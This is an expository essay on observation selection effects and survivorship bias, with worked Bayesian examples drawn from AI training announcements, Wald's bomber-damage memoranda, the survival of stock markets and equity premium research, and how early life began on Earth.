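# Drawing conclusions from a single case that had to pass a filter to be seen

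## How a filter changes what one case can show

Evidence usually has to meet some condition before anyone can see it. Archaeologists measure the bones that lasted, and readers of company announcements hear mostly about projects that worked. When the condition is related to the question being studied, the evidence misleads anyone who treats it as a fair sample. This distortion is called an observation selection effect. It is hard to notice when there is only one case, because there are no others to compare it with. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1930s. In the 1970s, cosmologists and philosophers took up a version in which the condition is that an observer exists. *Anthropic Bias*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), developed their scattered arguments into a general theory.

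Suppose a laboratory announces that it has successfully trained an AI model by a new method. Each training run fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to data or rewards, and runs can fail. A reader considering the method wants to know how often they fail, but her only evidence is one successful run.

What counts as one run is somewhat unclear, because the run in the announcement may be the last of several attempts, or several attempts joined together. Every run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, so a laboratory can start the same run with ten seeds and keep the one that went well. It can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and go back to it when something breaks.

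θ is the chance that a run with this method succeeds. For simplicity, θ is either 0.9, if the method is reliable, or 0.1, if it is not. The prior is the probability that the reader gives each of these hypotheses before the announcement, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. One success has a likelihood of 0.9 if the method is reliable and 0.1 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a reader who began at even odds ends with a posterior of 0.9 that the method is reliable.

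That calculation does not account for how she came to see the run. A filter is any process that lets people see some outcomes and hides others. The selection probability, s(x), is the chance that a case with outcome x is seen. For a laboratory that announces every success and hides every failure, s = 1 for a success and s = 0 for a failure. The attempt count, N, is the number of cases that could have been seen, including those that failed or stayed hidden.

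At the extreme, a filter produces the same observation whatever the truth is. The standard example comes from *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington's 1938 Tarner Lectures. An ichthyologist casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and concludes that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that the net lets the small ones through, the ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish" (as quoted by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive). Eddington used the net to represent the senses and concepts that physicists bring to the world, but the example also illustrates a simpler statistical point. Let x be a creature's length. The net has s(x) = 0 below two inches, so every catch consists of creatures at least that long, whatever the ocean contains. An ocean full of minnows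 and an ocean with none both give this observation a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 to 1, however many times the net is cast.

The net sorts only by length, so the catch is still decent evidence about gills, at least among creatures over two inches. A filter spoils inference about the trait it sorts by and any trait correlated with it, but leaves the rest of the evidence usable.

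### The general formula

Take a single attempt. Its outcome x has probability p(x|θ), and once x has happened the chance that anyone observes it is s(x). Adding this up over every possible outcome gives the chance that one attempt yields something observable:

S(θ) = ∫ p(x|θ) s(x) dx

For the laboratory that announces only successes, S(θ) is just θ.

By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that an observable attempt had outcome x is p(x|θ)s(x)/S(θ). Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, calls this a weighted distribution and traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's work of 1934. In one of Rao's examples, two parents can each carry the gene for albinism without showing it, and researchers can recognise such a couple only if it has an albino child. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of albinism. Among carrier couples with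 two children, 7 in 16 have at least one albino child. A geneticist who simply counted the children in those families would find that, on average, four sevenths of them, or 57 per cent, were albino. Fitting the weighted distribution instead would give her the correct rate of 25 per cent.

With N attempts, each independent of the others and each with the same θ, the chance that none is observable is (1 − S)^N. The chance that at least one is observable is therefore 1 − (1 − S)^N. Suppose someone then picks one of the observable cases at random and reports it. Every observable case follows the same weighted distribution, so the reported one does too, however many there were to choose from. The likelihood of the report is the product of the two parts:

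L(θ) = [1 − (1 − S)^N] × p(x|θ) s(x) / S

The factor in square brackets is the chance that there is anything to report. The factor after it is the chance that the reported case looks the way it does, given that there is one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, arrive at the same structure while asking how common life is in the universe. They imagine someone running a huge simulation in which beings may or may not arise. If none arise, the program reports that there were none. If some do, it picks one at random and returns its details, which are the data.

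The s(x) in the numerator is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels when hypotheses are compared, and only the S in the denominator corrects for the filter. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, report that the most common mistake astronomers make with this correction is to include the detection probability in the numerator and leave it out of the normalisation. In their example, gravitational waves, heavier pairs of colliding objects produce stronger signals. The volume of space in which a detector can pick up the lighter pairs grows as the 15/6 power of a measure of their mass, so doubling that mass makes the volume about 5.7 times as large. A catalogue of detections therefore has a larger share of heavy pairs than the population does. Astronomers can correct for this by dividing by the fraction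 of all events that the detector would find under each theory of the population.

When N = 1, the square bracket in the formula equals S and cancels the S underneath, leaving p(x|θ)s(x). The filter then doesn't change the ordinary inference, because a reader who knew that exactly one run was under way would have inferred a failure from the laboratory's silence. When N is very large and S is above zero, the bracket approaches 1 on every hypothesis, leaving only the weighted distribution. For a bare success, that is θ/θ, which equals 1 for every θ.

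### The nine-to-one example

Between those limits, a single success quickly becomes weaker evidence. The table gives the figures for the method that succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, when the reader learns only that at least one run succeeded.

| Attempts | Chance of a success to report if θ is 0.9 | Chance of a success to report if θ is 0.1 | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for 0.9, from even odds |
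|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.99997 | 1.00003 | 0.50 |

The column for the reliable method hardly changes after the second row. Nearly all of the loss comes from the bad method, because each extra attempt gives it another chance to produce the one success that the reader hears about.

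Even at a hundred attempts, she can still learn something from the success, though it doesn't help her choose between these two hypotheses. A method that works one time in a thousand has about a 0.095 chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred runs, so the announcement still favours a success rate of 0.9 over one of 0.001 by more than 10 to 1. Brewer and colleagues find the same for life on other planets. With N planets, the fact that somebody exists supports success rates above roughly 1/N but barely distinguishes among them.

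Usually the reader doesn't know N, so she has to average the likelihoods over the values she thinks possible. If she gives equal chances to one attempt and to a hundred, the announcement has probability 0.95 if the method is reliable and 0.55 if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.7. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 9 and 1, would wrongly give 5. The correct ratio is lower because a bad method is much more likely to produce an announcement when there are many hidden attempts. A reader who doesn't know even the scale of N is worse off still. Mandel and colleagues consider a prior proportional to 1/N, a common way to express that kind of ignorance, and show that under it the number of detections provides no information. Only the normalised part of the likelihood remains, as if N were known to be enormous.

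The reader also has to decide which attempts to count. If the laboratory keeps trying until something works and then announces it, a success was bound to come for any θ above zero, and the announcement alone favours neither hypothesis. If the reader had never heard of the laboratory before its press release, she should count the runs at every laboratory that was trying the same method and whose press release would have reached her in the same way. The formula also treats the attempts as independent, but runs that share code and data may succeed or fail together. Five runs that are certain to have the same outcome amount to a single attempt, and the ratio goes back up to 9.

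A count of the failures changes the conclusion much more than an estimate of the number of attempts does. In Rao's likelihood for a sample where the investigator knows how many cases the filter removed, but not their values, each removed case contributes a factor of 1 − S. Suppose the laboratory reports that four of its five runs failed. The evidence then favours the *unreliable* method by 729 to 1, whereas "five runs, at least one success" favoured the reliable method by 2.4 to 1. The success is the same in both cases, but four failures in five runs would be very unlikely if θ were 0.9, and a reader who hears only about the success doesn't know about the failures.

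### What the details still show

When N is large, any evidence the case still provides comes from its details. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of successful runs finish without a return to a checkpoint if the method is reliable, and only 10 per cent do if it is unreliable. The laboratory mentions that its run finished without one. With a single attempt, the success and the clean finish multiply to give a ratio of 54 to 1 in favour of reliability. With a hundred attempts, the success provides almost no evidence, but the clean finish still favours reliability by 6 to 1, because that ratio compares rates among successful runs. In astrobiology, the early start of life on Earth is a detail of this sort. This reasoning holds only if the filter ignores the detail. If the laboratory would have announced only a clean success, then with a hundred attempts the clean finish also becomes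 weak evidence. An unreliable method has a 1 in 100 chance of a clean success per run, so the chance of at least one in a hundred runs is about 0.63, and the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

Collecting more cases that have passed the same filter does not help either. Bostrom imagines telepaths who ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them say yes, but this gives no reason to think that intelligent life evolves easily, because only planets where it did could send an answer. He adds that the survey does become informative if the telepaths know how many aliens replied and how many planets there are, because they can then estimate how often intelligent life evolves. He also notes that if every alien reported an Earth-like planet, this would suggest that intelligence seldom arises on other kinds of planet, since the filter did not require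 the planets to be Earth-like.

Everything so far assumes that someone picked the reported case at random from the observable ones. Other ways of picking give other likelihoods, sometimes for the same sentence. Bostrom's example is an angel who knows that God has created either one universe or many, and who hears from a messenger that a particular universe exists. If the messenger went looking for any universe and found this one, he would have brought back news of that kind either way, so it gives the angel no reason to believe in many. If he set out to learn whether this particular universe exists, the news favours many, because a God who makes more universes is more likely to have made that one. Similarly, "Run 7 succeeded" is worth 9 to 1 at any value of N if the laboratory's reader had asked about run 7 beforehand, but almost nothing if the laboratory looked through a hundred runs for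 a success and came upon run 7. If the laboratory announced the *best* of its hundred runs, the formula needs changing, because a run's chance of selection then depends on how the other ninety-nine turned out.

### Three kinds of filter

A filter can act on the observer, on the case or on the report.

The filter on observers applies when nobody would be there to have the evidence if things had gone otherwise. Human beings, for example, find that intelligent life evolved on their planet. Bostrom points out that they would find this however small the proportion of suitable planets where it evolves, as long as it evolved somewhere. They therefore can't use the finding to tell whether intelligent life is common or rare in the cosmos. In a well-known puzzle, a prisoner who notices that an entire firing squad has missed him has the same kind of evidence. Bostrom uses the term "observation selection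 effect" only for this filter, though the wider sense, which covers any condition on the evidence, is also useful.

When a filter acts on cases, the observer is safe but the case might not have survived to be seen. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the surviving cases as representative of all the cases that started. The famous example is Abraham Wald's wartime work on damaged aircraft, but Rao gives another from ancient graves in Africa. Anthropologists could measure the capacity of whole skulls but not broken ones, and they normally averaged the measurements they had. Rao and his colleagues instead used the whole skulls to work out how capacity depends on length, breadth and height, then predicted the capacity of the broken skulls from the dimensions that could still be measured. In at least two series, the broken skulls had larger predicted capacities on average. Small skulls had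 survived burial better, so averaging only the whole skulls underestimated the population's capacity. Rao acknowledges that their method assumes capacity is related to the other dimensions in the same way in whole and broken skulls, even though their averages differ.

The filter on reports depends on someone choosing to report, as when a laboratory announces a run or a person answers a poll. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled Americans on the presidential election and predicted a large win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, which missed many poorer voters. Bostrom notes that nonresponse did as much harm, because the people who chose to reply differed from those who didn't.

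A case may have to pass through more than one filter. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 about a man whose hosts in a temple showed him a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. When they asked whether he now acknowledged the gods' power, he replied, "where are they painted that were drowned after their vows?" The drowned did not survive to commission a painting. Bacon adds that people notice when an omen comes true and ignore the far more frequent times it doesn't, which filters what they report. When filters act in sequence, the probability that a case passes all of them is the product of the probabilities of passing each one, given that it passed those before. If half of a laboratory's good runs survive a budget review and the laboratory publishes a fifth of those, s for a good run is 0.1.

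Bacon's sailors also help to distinguish a filter on observers from filters on cases and reports. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, which reprints the opening chapter of Bostrom's book, argues that the drowned sailors were observable in the relevant sense. Nobody in 1620 could inspect the sea bed, but people on shore could have observed that the sailors were missing. When a filter acts on cases or reports, someone remains who can count what is missing, or at least notice that no report came. If it acts on observers, and observers could arise in only one place, a failure there would leave no one to notice anything. Because of this difference, the square bracket in the formula, the chance that there is anything to report, is in dispute. Its meaning is plain for the laboratory's reader, since she exists whether or not any run succeeds. If her existence depended on a success, it would be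 much less obvious what she could conclude from that success.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have two main rules for this situation. The self-sampling assumption is that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some group. The self-indication assumption is that one's own existence favours hypotheses under which more observers exist.

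Self-sampling and self-indication disagree on a small example from Bostrom. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine makes two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man knows the whole set-up. Under self-sampling, a man in one of the rooms should give heads a probability of 1/2. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes the procedure as keeping the ordinary probabilities for the possible worlds and applying the random draw only to one's place within each of them. Under self-indication, he should give heads a probability of 2/3, because heads makes twice as many men. Then the lights go on and he sees that his beard is black. A black beard was certain on tails but had a probability of 1/2 on heads, so the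 probability of heads falls to 1/3 under self-sampling and 1/2 under self-indication.

Self-sampling and self-indication disagree because they differ on what would have happened if this observer had not had this evidence. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains that under self-sampling, a different member of the group would have been selected, whereas under self-indication, the observer would not have existed.

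Self-sampling needs a reference class, the group from which one reasons as if one had been drawn. The choice of class affects the answer here, though often it does not. Suppose the machine's world also contains 98 other people, who all live outside the rooms and know it. If the reference class is the men in the rooms, self-sampling still gives heads a probability of 1/2 in the dark. If the class is everybody, 2 people in 100 are in the rooms on heads and 1 in 99 on tails, so a man who finds himself in a room should give heads a probability of about 0.66, which is almost the self-indication answer. Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that the answer no longer depends on the class when one adopts self-sampling and self-indication together, provided the class includes everyone who could have observed what one has observed.

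Brewer and colleagues think the problem is only apparent, even without self-indication. In their example, a woman born in Wales knows nothing about the sizes of countries and tries to learn something from her place of birth. If she asks about shares rather than head-counts, her birth supports a larger Welsh share by the same factor whether she treats herself as a draw from Wales and the United States or from some larger population. The reference class only has to include everyone the question is about. This seems right for questions about shares, but it is less clear that it covers the coin, where the question is how many people the machine made. Both reference classes in that case contain all of those people, and they still give different answers.

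The two assumptions give different values for the square bracket in the formula. Bostrom rejects self-indication and holds that one's existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably have been no observers, which gives 1 − (1 − S)^N, as before. Self-indication replaces the bracket with the expected number of observers, which is N × S if each success produces one. The S then cancels at every value of N, whereas with Bostrom's bracket it cancels only when N is 1. The filter therefore makes no difference to someone whose existence depended on a success and who accepts self-indication. They are entitled to the full 9 to 1 after a hundred attempts or a billion.

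Each position has consequences that are hard to accept. Under self-sampling, people who learn that they are roughly the 50 billionth human to be born should favour a total of 100 billion humans over a total of 100 trillion by a thousand to one, which is the core of the "doomsday argument" for early extinction. Self-indication cancels that factor exactly, and the physicist Ken Olum is among those who have defended it. But Bostrom imagines physicists who are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A believer in self-indication would have to tell them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Brewer and colleagues encounter the same problem when they let the bracket grow with the expected number of observers. Starting from a prior spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, a person who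 knew only that she existed would conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

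## Survivorship bias in returning aircraft and surviving stock markets

If an air force sends out 400 bombers and 380 return, it knows that 20 were lost, even though nobody can examine them. That count is very useful, and the air force doesn't need the self-sampling or self-indication assumption to reason about the missing planes.

In about 1943, the mathematician Abraham Wald wrote eight memoranda on damaged aircraft at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Wald wanted to know how likely a plane was to survive a hit. His data were the number of planes that took part in a mission and the number of hits on each plane that came back.

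In his first example, 320 of 400 planes return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The remaining 20 don't return. The planes that came back had taken 102 hits between them and survived every one, so an analyst who looked only at them would conclude that hits are harmless.

Suppose that a plane survives any given hit with probability q, however many it has already taken. A plane that takes two hits then returns with probability q², one that takes three returns with probability q³, and so on. These are the selection probabilities. Wald imagines that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which score a hit without doing any harm, so that every plane comes home with its full tally. If 32 planes returned after one real hit, and a plane with one hit returns with probability q, then about 32/q planes would have come home with one dummy hit. The same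 reasoning gives 20/q² planes with two, 4/q³ with three, and so on. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 of the missing planes. Adding them to the 60 that came back damaged makes 80 planes that took at least one hit, so

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The only value of q between 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation is 0.851, so a hit brings a plane down about 15 per cent of the time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that value.

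| Hits | Planes that returned | Chance of surviving that many hits | Planes that would have had that many dummy hits | Planes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.85 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.72 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | | 80 | 20 |

The method also separates the fragility of the plane from the danger of the mission. In Wald's second example, 20 per cent of the planes are lost instead of 5 per cent, yet q is 0.87, almost the same as before. More planes go down mainly because the enemy hits them more often.

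### What the count of lost planes can't settle

The answer depends on the assumptions. If engine trouble had brought down ten of the twenty missing planes, the same equation would give a chance of about 8.5 per cent that a hit is fatal.

Wald spends most of his effort examining the assumption that each hit is as dangerous as the last. A plane that has already taken three hits may be easier to bring down with a fourth. If he assumes only that later hits are at least as dangerous as earlier ones, he can no longer calculate the exact chance of surviving a given number of hits, but he can calculate a lower limit. The limit is still 0.85 for one hit. It is 0.52 for three hits and 0.09 for five, compared with 0.45 when all hits are equally dangerous. The figure of 0.09 comes from the extreme case in which the first four hits never bring down a plane and all 20 lost planes fell to their fifth. Twenty-two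 planes would then have taken five hits, and two of them came back. Without the count of lost planes, he could not calculate a lower limit.

The estimate is also subject to random error. In an example with 500 planes, of which 25 are lost, Wald's best estimate of the chance that a hit is fatal is 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 9 and 20 per cent.

Wald became famous for asking which part of a plane is most vulnerable. Suppose all the holes in the returning planes are in one area. The enemy may never hit the rest of the plane, or every hit on the rest may be fatal. Wald points out that damage to the returning planes can't distinguish these two explanations, so the analyst has to find out separately where hits land, either from the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they strike.

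In his worked example, which uses hypothetical data, Wald assumes that each part of a plane receives hits in proportion to the area it presents to the enemy. Of 400 planes, 359 return, with 202 hits between them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is again 0.85. To get the chance of surviving a hit to a particular part, he multiplies 0.85 by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divides by its share of the area.

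| Part | Share of area | Holes in returning planes | Share of holes | Chance that a hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 27% | 0.02 |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take a hit. Putting the armour where there are fewest holes, as people often summarise the lesson, would be as wrong as putting it where there are most. The fuel system has the fewest because it is small, and a hit there is no deadlier than average. The engines stand out because they have fewer holes than expected for their area.

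This makes the result quite sensitive to the assumption about area. If 20 per cent of hits had landed on the engines instead of 27, the estimated chance that an engine hit is fatal would fall from 0.39 to 0.18, and no one could detect the mistake by examining the returning planes.

### The popular story

In the best-known version of the story, military officers want to add armour to the fuselage, where the holes are, and Wald tells them to put it on the engines instead. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and describe no argument with officers.

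The core of the story has better support. W. Allen Wallis, who had worked with Wald in the group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. He added that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat were spread evenly, and based his methods on that assumption. Wald says almost nothing about what the military should do. Casselman writes that he says nothing, but in the last memorandum Wald remarks that results like these could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". The data behind that remark are also hypothetical. In them, the deadliest combination of weapon and location is a 20-millimetre cannon shell in the engine, which brings the plane down 53 per cent of the time.

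The familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots is modern. War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* dates the concept to 2005 and credits it to the designer Cameron Moll. Wald's memoranda contain tables and equations but no drawing of a plane.

Wald may still have given the advice, because his surviving papers also passed through a filter. Wallis found them around 1980 in a box of loose papers he had taken home when the group closed. He gave the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who, Casselman reports, read everything in it and kept only the package by Wald. A note to the Air Force about engines could easily have been lost along the way.

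### A stock market that never hit the floor

Wald had hundreds of returning planes, but economists who study the long-run return on shares have often had only one market, the United States. Over the twentieth century, American shares returned far more than safe assets such as government bills. Economists call this difference the equity premium, and consider it a puzzle because standard theories of how much people dislike risk can't easily explain why it is so large.

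Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, asked how much of a high return could come from the fact that the market had to survive to be studied. William Goetzmann describes the model in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (2000). A market's price follows a random walk with some average growth rate, and if it falls to a set floor, the market drops out of the record for good. Investors who lived through the period faced the whole range of outcomes, but an economist who studies it later sees only the price series that never touched the floor.

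An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine many markets whose true average growth is zero, measured in logarithms so that a halving cancels a doubling. Each fluctuates by 20 per cent a year and fails if it falls to a quarter of its starting price. Over 75 years, about 42 per cent of the markets fail. Because the average over all the markets must be zero and each failure counts as a fall of three quarters, the survivors must have risen by an average of 1.4 per cent a year to balance the failures. A typical survivor finishes at about 2.8 times its starting price, though buyers at the start had no reason to expect growth.

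| Floor, as a share of the starting price | Markets that fail within 75 years | Average growth of the survivors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 18% | 0.7% |
| One quarter | 42% | 1.4% |
| One half | 69% | 2.0% |

Survival also produces patterns that look like economic laws. If the same markets fluctuate by 30 per cent a year instead of 20, with the floor still at a quarter, the survivors' growth rises from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent. An economist comparing surviving markets would find that the riskier ones had higher returns, as textbooks predict, even though none of them had any expected growth. Brown and colleagues call this link between risk and return spurious. They also find that a surviving market's average return is higher near the beginning of the period than near the end. In the model, a market that starts close to the floor has to climb away from it to survive, whereas one already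 far above it can survive almost any movement. Goetzmann adds that surviving series appear to return to a normal level after extreme movements, because the ones that kept drifting downwards are missing. Investors who "buy the dip" because it has always worked in America are relying partly on this effect.

### How much of the American return was survival

The model shows that survival *can* inflate returns, but finding out whether it did requires data from other markets. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) assembled share price indexes for 39 countries from the 1920s onward. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, the highest rate of any country. The median for the others was 0.8 per cent. Over 75 years, an investment grows to more than 23 times its original value at the American rate and slightly less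 than doubles at the median rate. These figures exclude dividends, which in America added more than 2 per cent a year over the later part of the period.

The gap between America and other countries is smaller when each country is weighted by the size of its economy. By that measure, share prices outside the United States grew by 3.39 per cent a year, less than one point below the American figure. Goetzmann concludes that this gap is too small to explain the equity premium puzzle, though he thinks it is a good reason not to forecast future returns from the American past. The median describes a typical country, and many of the 39 were small. The weighted figure is more relevant to an investor in the 1920s who spread money across the world in proportion to economic output, and by that standard America was only moderately lucky.

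The effect is much larger for markets that closed and later reopened. Goetzmann reports that 11 "emerging" markets with older records returned an average of 1.3 per cent a year before they officially opened to investors and 23.7 per cent a year afterwards. Some of the difference may be real, since a country whose market reopens has often reformed its economy, but an investor using a database that starts at the reopening can't check this.

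Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argue that survival can't explain much of the American premium. They derive a mathematical relationship between a market's initial chance of surviving and the average bias among survivors, and argue that a large bias requires assuming an unrealistically high chance of failure. The table of invented markets shows the same trade-off. A bias of 2 points a year requires more than two thirds of markets to fail, and if only 18 per cent fail, the bias is 0.7 points. Giving the markets some true growth, as real ones presumably had, makes failures rarer and shrinks the bias further.

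This seems right but incomplete, because a market can do very badly without disappearing. Van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?*, also consider crashes. They model an investor who judges the risk of an American crash partly from what has happened in other countries, and attribute part of the measured premium to crashes that could have happened in the United States but didn't. They estimate that survivorship in this broader sense explains about a third of the American premium over the past century. That would be two percentage points of a six-point annual premium, and it doesn't require most of the world's stock markets to vanish.

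Whether good luck of this kind counts as a selection effect depends on why economists were studying America. If they had picked the country at random in 1920, its luck would be ordinary sampling error. But Dimson and colleagues (2006), in *The worldwide equity premium*, note that the American share of the world's stock market value grew from nothing in the 1790s to around half. They also say that much of the later research studied the United States because early research had focused on it and American data were easy to get. A market that had crashed and stayed small would have attracted less attention. So a market's chance of being studied probably rises with its performance, even among markets that never closed.

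Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty used a broad sample of developed countries to estimate how likely someone who holds shares for 30 years is to lose money after inflation. They put the chance at about 12 per cent, whereas American history alone makes such a loss look very unlikely. For someone saving for retirement, this estimate is probably more useful than the size of the bias in the average.

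### Finding the failures

Wald could correct for the missing planes because an air force keeps a list of the planes it sends out. From the total and an assumption about how hits work, he could estimate how many hits the lost planes had taken without information about any individual one. Economists had no such list of stock markets. They had to recover the failed markets one at a time from old records, which the National Bureau of Economic Research's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* calls "financial archeology". The results depended on the state of the records. An earlier version of Jorion and Goetzmann's study gave a median of 1.5 per cent for the other countries, almost twice the figure they published.

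To estimate an average return, Jorion and Goetzmann needed to know how much investors lost in the failed markets, as well as how many markets failed. When a market closed permanently, they assumed a loss of 75 per cent. When trading stopped and later resumed, as in Germany, they spread the fall in value evenly over the gap. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think this is far too generous. In their view, shares are worth nothing to an owner whose government has abolished property rights, even if the exchange reopens decades later. Assuming a loss of 100 per cent instead of 75 would lower any average that gives weight to the failed markets. It would barely change the median, because a market that lost three quarters of its value was probably already in the bottom half. Białkowski and Ronn had no access to price records for Russia in 1917 or China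 in 1949, but they argue that shareholders in both countries lost everything.

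## What life's early start on Earth shows about how easily life begins

Astronomers know of only one planet where life began, and they have no list of planets where it could have begun but didn't. Anyone who asks how often life begins has to live on a planet where it did, so the fact that Earth has life is weak evidence about the answer. The date when life began may be better evidence, because a detail of a filtered case is still informative if it didn't affect whether the case passed the filter.

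Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water 4.4 billion years ago. Rocks in Greenland that are 3.7 billion years old contain stromatolites, the layered structures that mats of microbes leave behind. Life therefore took at most 700 million years to start, on a planet whose habitable period will probably last more than five billion. Improbable events usually take a long time to happen, so the origin of life, or abiogenesis, can't be very improbable, and planets like the early Earth should often produce life. A commentary on the Greenland fossils concluded that "Life is not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing".

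The standard objection comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, whose 1983 argument about the evolution of intelligence applies equally to the origin of life. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will ever have observers. The astronomer David Kipping (2025) illustrates this with Earth's dates in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Suppose that evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first microbes to intelligent observers, and that the brightening Sun will end the biosphere in 0.9 billion years. Life then had to begin by 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve in time.

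Suppose life is so improbable that its one start was equally likely to come at any time in the 1.6 billion years between the first oceans and that deadline. It would still have come within the first 700 million years in 44 per cent of cases. The filter depends on the date, because we could not have observed a start after the deadline. How much the early start shows about how easily life begins depends on how strongly the filter favours early starts.

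### The first calculations

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...*, turned the naive argument into a calculation and tried to allow for the filter. They imagine a group of gamblers who have all won a daily lottery at least once within 12 days. One of them, picked at random, turns out to have won within the first three. If q is the chance of winning on any one day, the probability of this is

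[1 − (1 − q)³] / [1 − (1 − q)¹²]

This is close to 1 if winning is easy. If winning is very hard, it is close to 3/12, because a single rare win is equally likely to fall on any of the 12 days. The early win therefore favours an easy lottery over a nearly impossible one by up to 4 to 1.

For Earth, the group is the planets where life has begun, and a "day" is the longest life can have taken to appear, which they put at 600 million years. They assume that life could have taken at most two such days and still left time for observers to evolve. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that life arises on more than 13 per cent of planets like Earth within about a billion years.

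With one day out of two, the formula reduces to 1/(2 − q). That is 1/2 if life almost never begins and 1 if it always does, so the evidence favours one value of q over another by at most 2 to 1. Most of the confidence in ruling out everything below 13 per cent comes from the prior, which spreads q evenly between 0 and 1. Before seeing the evidence, anyone who holds that prior is 95 per cent sure that q is above 0.05, and so that life arises on more than 9.75 per cent of planets within two days. The early start raises that figure to 13 per cent.

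Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objected that an even prior on q makes a value between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and gives almost no weight to values such as one in a million. Someone who has no idea how hard it is to make life should be unsure even of the order of magnitude, so Brewer gave equal weight to every power of ten in the expected waiting time. With that prior, he could not calculate a 95 per cent limit, because the likelihood levels off above zero as the waiting time grows. The limit therefore depends on the longest waiting time one is willing to consider.

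Spiegel and Turner (2012) treated the filter more fully and reached the same conclusion in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They compare the time life took to appear with the time by which it had to appear for humans to exist now. The second time divided by the first is the most by which the evidence can raise the odds that the rate at which life begins is high rather than very low. If life appeared within 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion available, the ratio is 15. If it took 0.8 billion years and had only 0.9 billion, the ratio is 1.1, and the early start provides almost no evidence. They get a ratio of 300 only by assuming that life began within 10 million years, and they know of no direct evidence for that.

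They also run the calculation with three priors, using the 15 to 1 case. A prior that is even in the rate leads to the conclusion that life begins easily, while one that is even in the waiting time leads to the opposite conclusion. The evidence barely changes either result. The third prior gives equal weight to every power of ten, from one origin per trillion years to one per million. With this prior, the evidence lowers the probability that the rate is below one per billion years from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. Extending the prior to lower rates would raise the latter figure.

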